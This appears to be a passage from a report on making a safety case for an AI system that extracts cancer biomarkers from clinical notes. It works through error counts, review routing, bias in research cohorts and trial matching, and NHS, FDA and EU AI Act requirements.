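| The notes change | Monitoring, and a named person who can stop automatic acceptance | Local test before launch, then a log of alarms and responses |

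Passing all five tests doesn't prove the top claim, because the hazards can combine. Staff could test the claim directly by reading the full records of a random group of patients and listing those eligible for a trial. If they find 400 eligible patients and the software had suggested 372 of them, it found 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90 to 95%.

The same exercise shows how well the hospital did before it had the software. If doctors had referred only 240 of the 400 patients, the software is a large improvement even though it misses 28. That advantage could shrink if doctors stop referring patients because they expect the software to find everyone, so the hospital should keep counting doctors' own referrals after launch.

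### Adding up the errors

Suppose the notes contain 1,000 true biomarker mentions. The software produces 1,000 extractions, of which 920 are right, so precision and recall are both 92%. The hospital accepts 700 extractions with a 2% error rate, which lets through 14 errors. Reviewers check the other 300 and get 5% of them wrong, which adds 15. The software also missed 80 true mentions, almost three times the 29 errors left in the extractions.

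The reviewers' 15 mistakes can add to the omissions. The review queue contains 66 false biomarkers and 234 true ones, so if reviewers are equally likely to misjudge either kind, they keep about three false ones and delete about 12 true ones. The table compares this with other ways of using the same reviewers.

| Extractions reviewed | False biomarkers left | True mentions missing | Total errors |
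|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 300 at random | 57 | 94 | 151 |
| The 300 with the lowest scores | 17 | 92 | 109 |
| All 1,000 | 4 | 126 | 130 |

Routing removes most of the false biomarkers but slightly increases the number of missing ones. A hospital that measured only precision would see it rise from 92% to 98% and might not notice that recall had fallen from 92% to 91%. Reviewing everything leaves more errors than routing does, because reviewers see many more correct extractions and wrongly delete some of them. In practice, automation bias may make reviewers less likely to delete correct extractions and more likely to keep false ones. Even a perfect reviewer who checked all 1,000 extractions would not find the 80 mentions that were never extracted.

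Better recall would therefore help more than a stricter threshold. Raising recall from 92% to 94% would recover 20 more mentions, while a threshold strict enough to catch every accepted error would remove only 14.

For trial matching, the hospital should count misses per patient as well as per mention, because for most patients the software only needs to find a result once. If a HER2 result appears in three notes and the software misses each mention independently 8% of the time, it misses all three for about one patient in 2,000. If all three notes contain the same copied shorthand, the chance of missing all three could be close to 8%.

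### When the same output feeds a research cohort

An error in a research dataset doesn't directly change anyone's care, but it can bias a finding that later affects many patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance for drug studies based on health records, asks researchers to consider how many patients a variable misclassifies and whether the errors differ between the groups they compare.

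Suppose 200 patients are HER2-positive and 40 of them (20%) die within six months. The software finds 184 of the 200, a recall of 92%. If the 16 missed patients are typical, the death rate in the dataset stays at 20%. But patients who die early may have fewer notes, and so fewer chances for the software to find the result. If ten of the 16 died early, the dataset has 30 deaths among 184 patients, or 16%. Recall is 92% in both cases, but in the second the dataset understates the death rate.

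A safety case for research therefore needs recall broken down by outcome, treatment and patient group. Research can sometimes tolerate more errors overall. FDA accepts that some misclassification may not matter when researchers are looking for early signs of a safety problem or expect a large effect. But research lacks the nurse's check, because nobody opens each patient's laboratory report in a cohort of thousands.

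Researchers also need to know why a value is missing. FDA distinguishes between a test that nobody ordered, one that was ordered but not performed, one whose result never reached the data source, and one whose result is in the source but inaccessible or lost in processing. A missed extraction belongs to the last group, but in the finished dataset it looks the same as a test that was never done.

Chart review can separate some of these cases. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025), a study of whole-person health, it recovered 48 of 177 missing measurements (27%). For homocysteine, a blood test, reviewers found supporting information for 23 of 52 patients. The missing measurements were values such as laboratory results and vital signs, so the rates may differ for biomarkers in free text.

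### When the same output feeds a treatment decision

An error in extracting HER2 status could expose a patient to a drug that won't help or deny them one that would. If such an error is as bad as 2,000 extra reviews, the system should accept a result without review only when the probability that it is correct is at least 0.9995. To show with 95% confidence that accepted results are wrong no more than once in 2,000, the hospital would have to check about 6,000 independent accepted extractions and find no errors.

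Few hospitals could collect that evidence for one biomarker, and checking the result takes a minute or two. The doctor should therefore read the laboratory report every time, whatever the score. The software can still save time by finding the report. If it finds nothing, it should show which documents it searched, so that the doctor doesn't mistake a blank for a negative result.

### Is routing a real safeguard?

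Routing works if errors are concentrated among the low scores. In the example of 1,000 extractions, the lowest-scoring 30% contain 66 of the 80 false biomarkers. Reviewing those 300 extractions removes 63 false biomarkers, while reviewing 300 chosen at random removes 23. A hospital has to show that errors are concentrated this way in its own notes, because biomarker errors were not in Jiwani and colleagues' test on MIMIC-III.

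Any system that routes by score alone lets through the errors that nobody suspects, such as "ER" in "admitted to ER" with a score of 0.999. A hospital can add rules that ignore the score, such as sending every "ER" in an admission note to a reviewer, and can check random samples of accepted extractions to measure what still gets through. Neither method works well for rare errors that no one has thought of. If a confident error affects one accepted extraction in 2,000, a random sample of 300 has an 86% chance of containing none.

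Human review may also be specified but do little in practice. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 44 specified human oversight, but only nine described monitoring after deployment. The gap is partly due to study design, since only nine of the studies took place in real clinical work. Still, describing oversight does not show that it works. In the example, a reviewer who approves everything leaves all 80 false biomarkers in the database. One who catches half of the errors in the queue leaves 47, and one who catches 95% leaves 17. The safety case should therefore include the measured share of queued errors that reviewers catch, and the hospital should stop counting review as a safeguard if that share falls too far.

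A review queue can also make a weak model look acceptable. Suppose a second model produces 1,000 extractions, 800 of them right, and misses 200 true mentions. With a strict enough threshold, it might accept 300 extractions, and its supplier could advertise the same 98% accuracy on accepted output as the better model's supplier. But reviewers would check 700 extractions instead of 300, and 200 mentions would be missing instead of 80.

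This is a good reason to set minimum values for coverage and recall as well as a maximum error rate. A model that defers most of its cases may still be acceptable, since the cancer registries' software does this and still saves work. However, registrars read the deferred reports in full, so they can find what the software missed, which reviewers can't do if they see only extracted spans.

### Comparing extracted data with human abstraction

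Hospitals and researchers can draw on existing work for some of these tests. In *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose VALID, a framework for cancer data that language models extract from health records. It comes from Flatiron Health, an oncology data company, and combines three kinds of check.

The first compares each variable with the work of expert human abstractors. According to Medical Economics (2025), Flatiron compared a language model with a primary abstractor and a duplicate one. Agreement between the two abstractors provides a baseline for the model. If the model agrees with the first abstractor on 94% of HER2 results, it is about as consistent as another person would be when the two abstractors agree on 95%, but poor when they agree on 99%.

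The second kind of check looks for implausible or inconsistent data. For example, software could flag a patient who received trastuzumab but has no HER2-positive result. The drug targets HER2, so the extractor may have missed the test. Consistency checks are one of the few ways to find omissions without reading every note, but they work only when something else in the record points to the missing result.

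The third kind repeats an analysis with the extracted data and compares the result with one from human-abstracted data or an external standard. In the earlier example of 200 HER2-positive patients, this could show that the extracted data gave a six-month death rate of 16% instead of 20%. Estevez and colleagues also recommend breaking the results down by demographic group to check whether the model works worse for some patients.

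A matching answer doesn't show that the individual records are right. If a dataset omits 50 HER2-positive patients and includes 50 false ones with similar survival, the survival curve will hardly change. A researcher might accept that, but a trial recruiter using the same data would miss up to 50 eligible patients. Evidence from the third check is therefore much weaker for trial matching than for research. Flatiron sells data of this kind, so tests by outside groups would strengthen the case for the framework.

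### The NHS standards

In England, the clinical risk standard DCB0129 requires health IT manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A second standard, DCB0160, requires care organisations to assess and manage the risks of deploying and using the products (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). For DCB0129, NHS England asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log (*Clinical Safety*).

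The division suits an extractor because its supplier and the hospital know different things. The supplier can describe the model's training data and known weaknesses. But its safety case can't replace the hospital's, because only the hospital can find out how often its doctors write "ER" for emergency room, or how many errors its reviewers catch.

According to the review, health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. NHS England's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, less precisely describes them as legally required. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty and extend it to IT providers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

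The current versions of the standards date from 2018. In 11 focus groups in 2025, suppliers, care providers and safety experts identified AI governance as a gap and called for stronger monitoring after launch. NHS England's consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

The standards apply to health IT systems used in patient care, so they probably cover trial matching in an oncology clinic. They don't seem to cover an extractor that only builds a research dataset and can't affect patients' care.

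### FDA guidance on decision support

In the United States, the question is whether the software counts as a medical device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a radiologist's report.
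3. It supports health professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

An extractor that reads "EGFR mutation detected" in a report can meet the first criterion. Software that recommends treatments based on a file of gene variants from a sequencing machine cannot, because the FDA treats the file as a pattern from a signal.

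The fourth criterion is the hardest for an extractor to meet. In one of FDA's examples of a non-device, a doctor enters the result of an EGFR test and the software lists the approved treatments. If an extractor supplies the result instead, the doctor must be able to see where it came from. In another example, software reads a patient's record and mammography report and suggests follow-up options. FDA classes it as a device, partly because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the record. Showing the source sentence beside each biomarker would address that problem.

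FDA also recommends telling the doctor about missing or unexpected input. When an extractor finds no HER2 result, the notes may not contain one, or the extractor may have missed it. The message "no HER2 result found in 12 documents" is accurate in either case, but "HER2 not tested" may be wrong. Urgent uses fail the fourth criterion because the doctor has too little time to check. Software that reads a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs a transfer is therefore a device.

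The guidance has no example of trial matching. FDA's separate list, *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices*, includes software that helps match patients with potentially suitable trials, but only as patient education that doesn't aid clinical decisions. It is less clear how FDA would treat a tool that recommends trials to doctors as treatment options. Software that only fills a research database would normally fall outside the definition of a device, because it has no role in diagnosing or treating a patient.

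An extractor can fall outside the definition and still be inaccurate, because the four criteria cover what the software does and whether a doctor can check it, and they set no maximum error rate. The guidance is also non-binding.

### FDA guidance on health-record data

The guidance on health-record data discussed earlier applies when a company uses such data in a study to support an FDA decision about a drug's safety or effectiveness. If the company plans to extract data with AI, FDA recommends that the study protocol describe the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised its training, and the validation results. The protocol and the analysis plan should also cover how the AI extraction affects data quality.

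FDA notes that these methods still need much human curation, which adds its own variability. The protocol for a system that defers uncertain cases should therefore describe the reviewers and the deferral threshold as well as the model. If the company changed the threshold during data collection, for example, the data could have different error rates before and after the change.

This guidance is also non-binding, and it doesn't cover studies of medical devices or research that isn't submitted to FDA. Using an extractor only to find trial candidates would probably fall outside it too, if trial staff then confirm each biomarker and collect the study data themselves.

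### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For a biomarker extractor, a review screen alone would be weak evidence of effective oversight. Reviewers would also need to know about failures such as "ER", and someone would need the authority to switch off automatic acceptance.

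An extractor can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It can also be high-risk if its use is on the Act's separate list. An extractor that only fills a research database would usually meet neither condition, so Article 14 would not apply. The EU amended the start dates for these duties in 2026, so a supplier should check the current date for its type of system.
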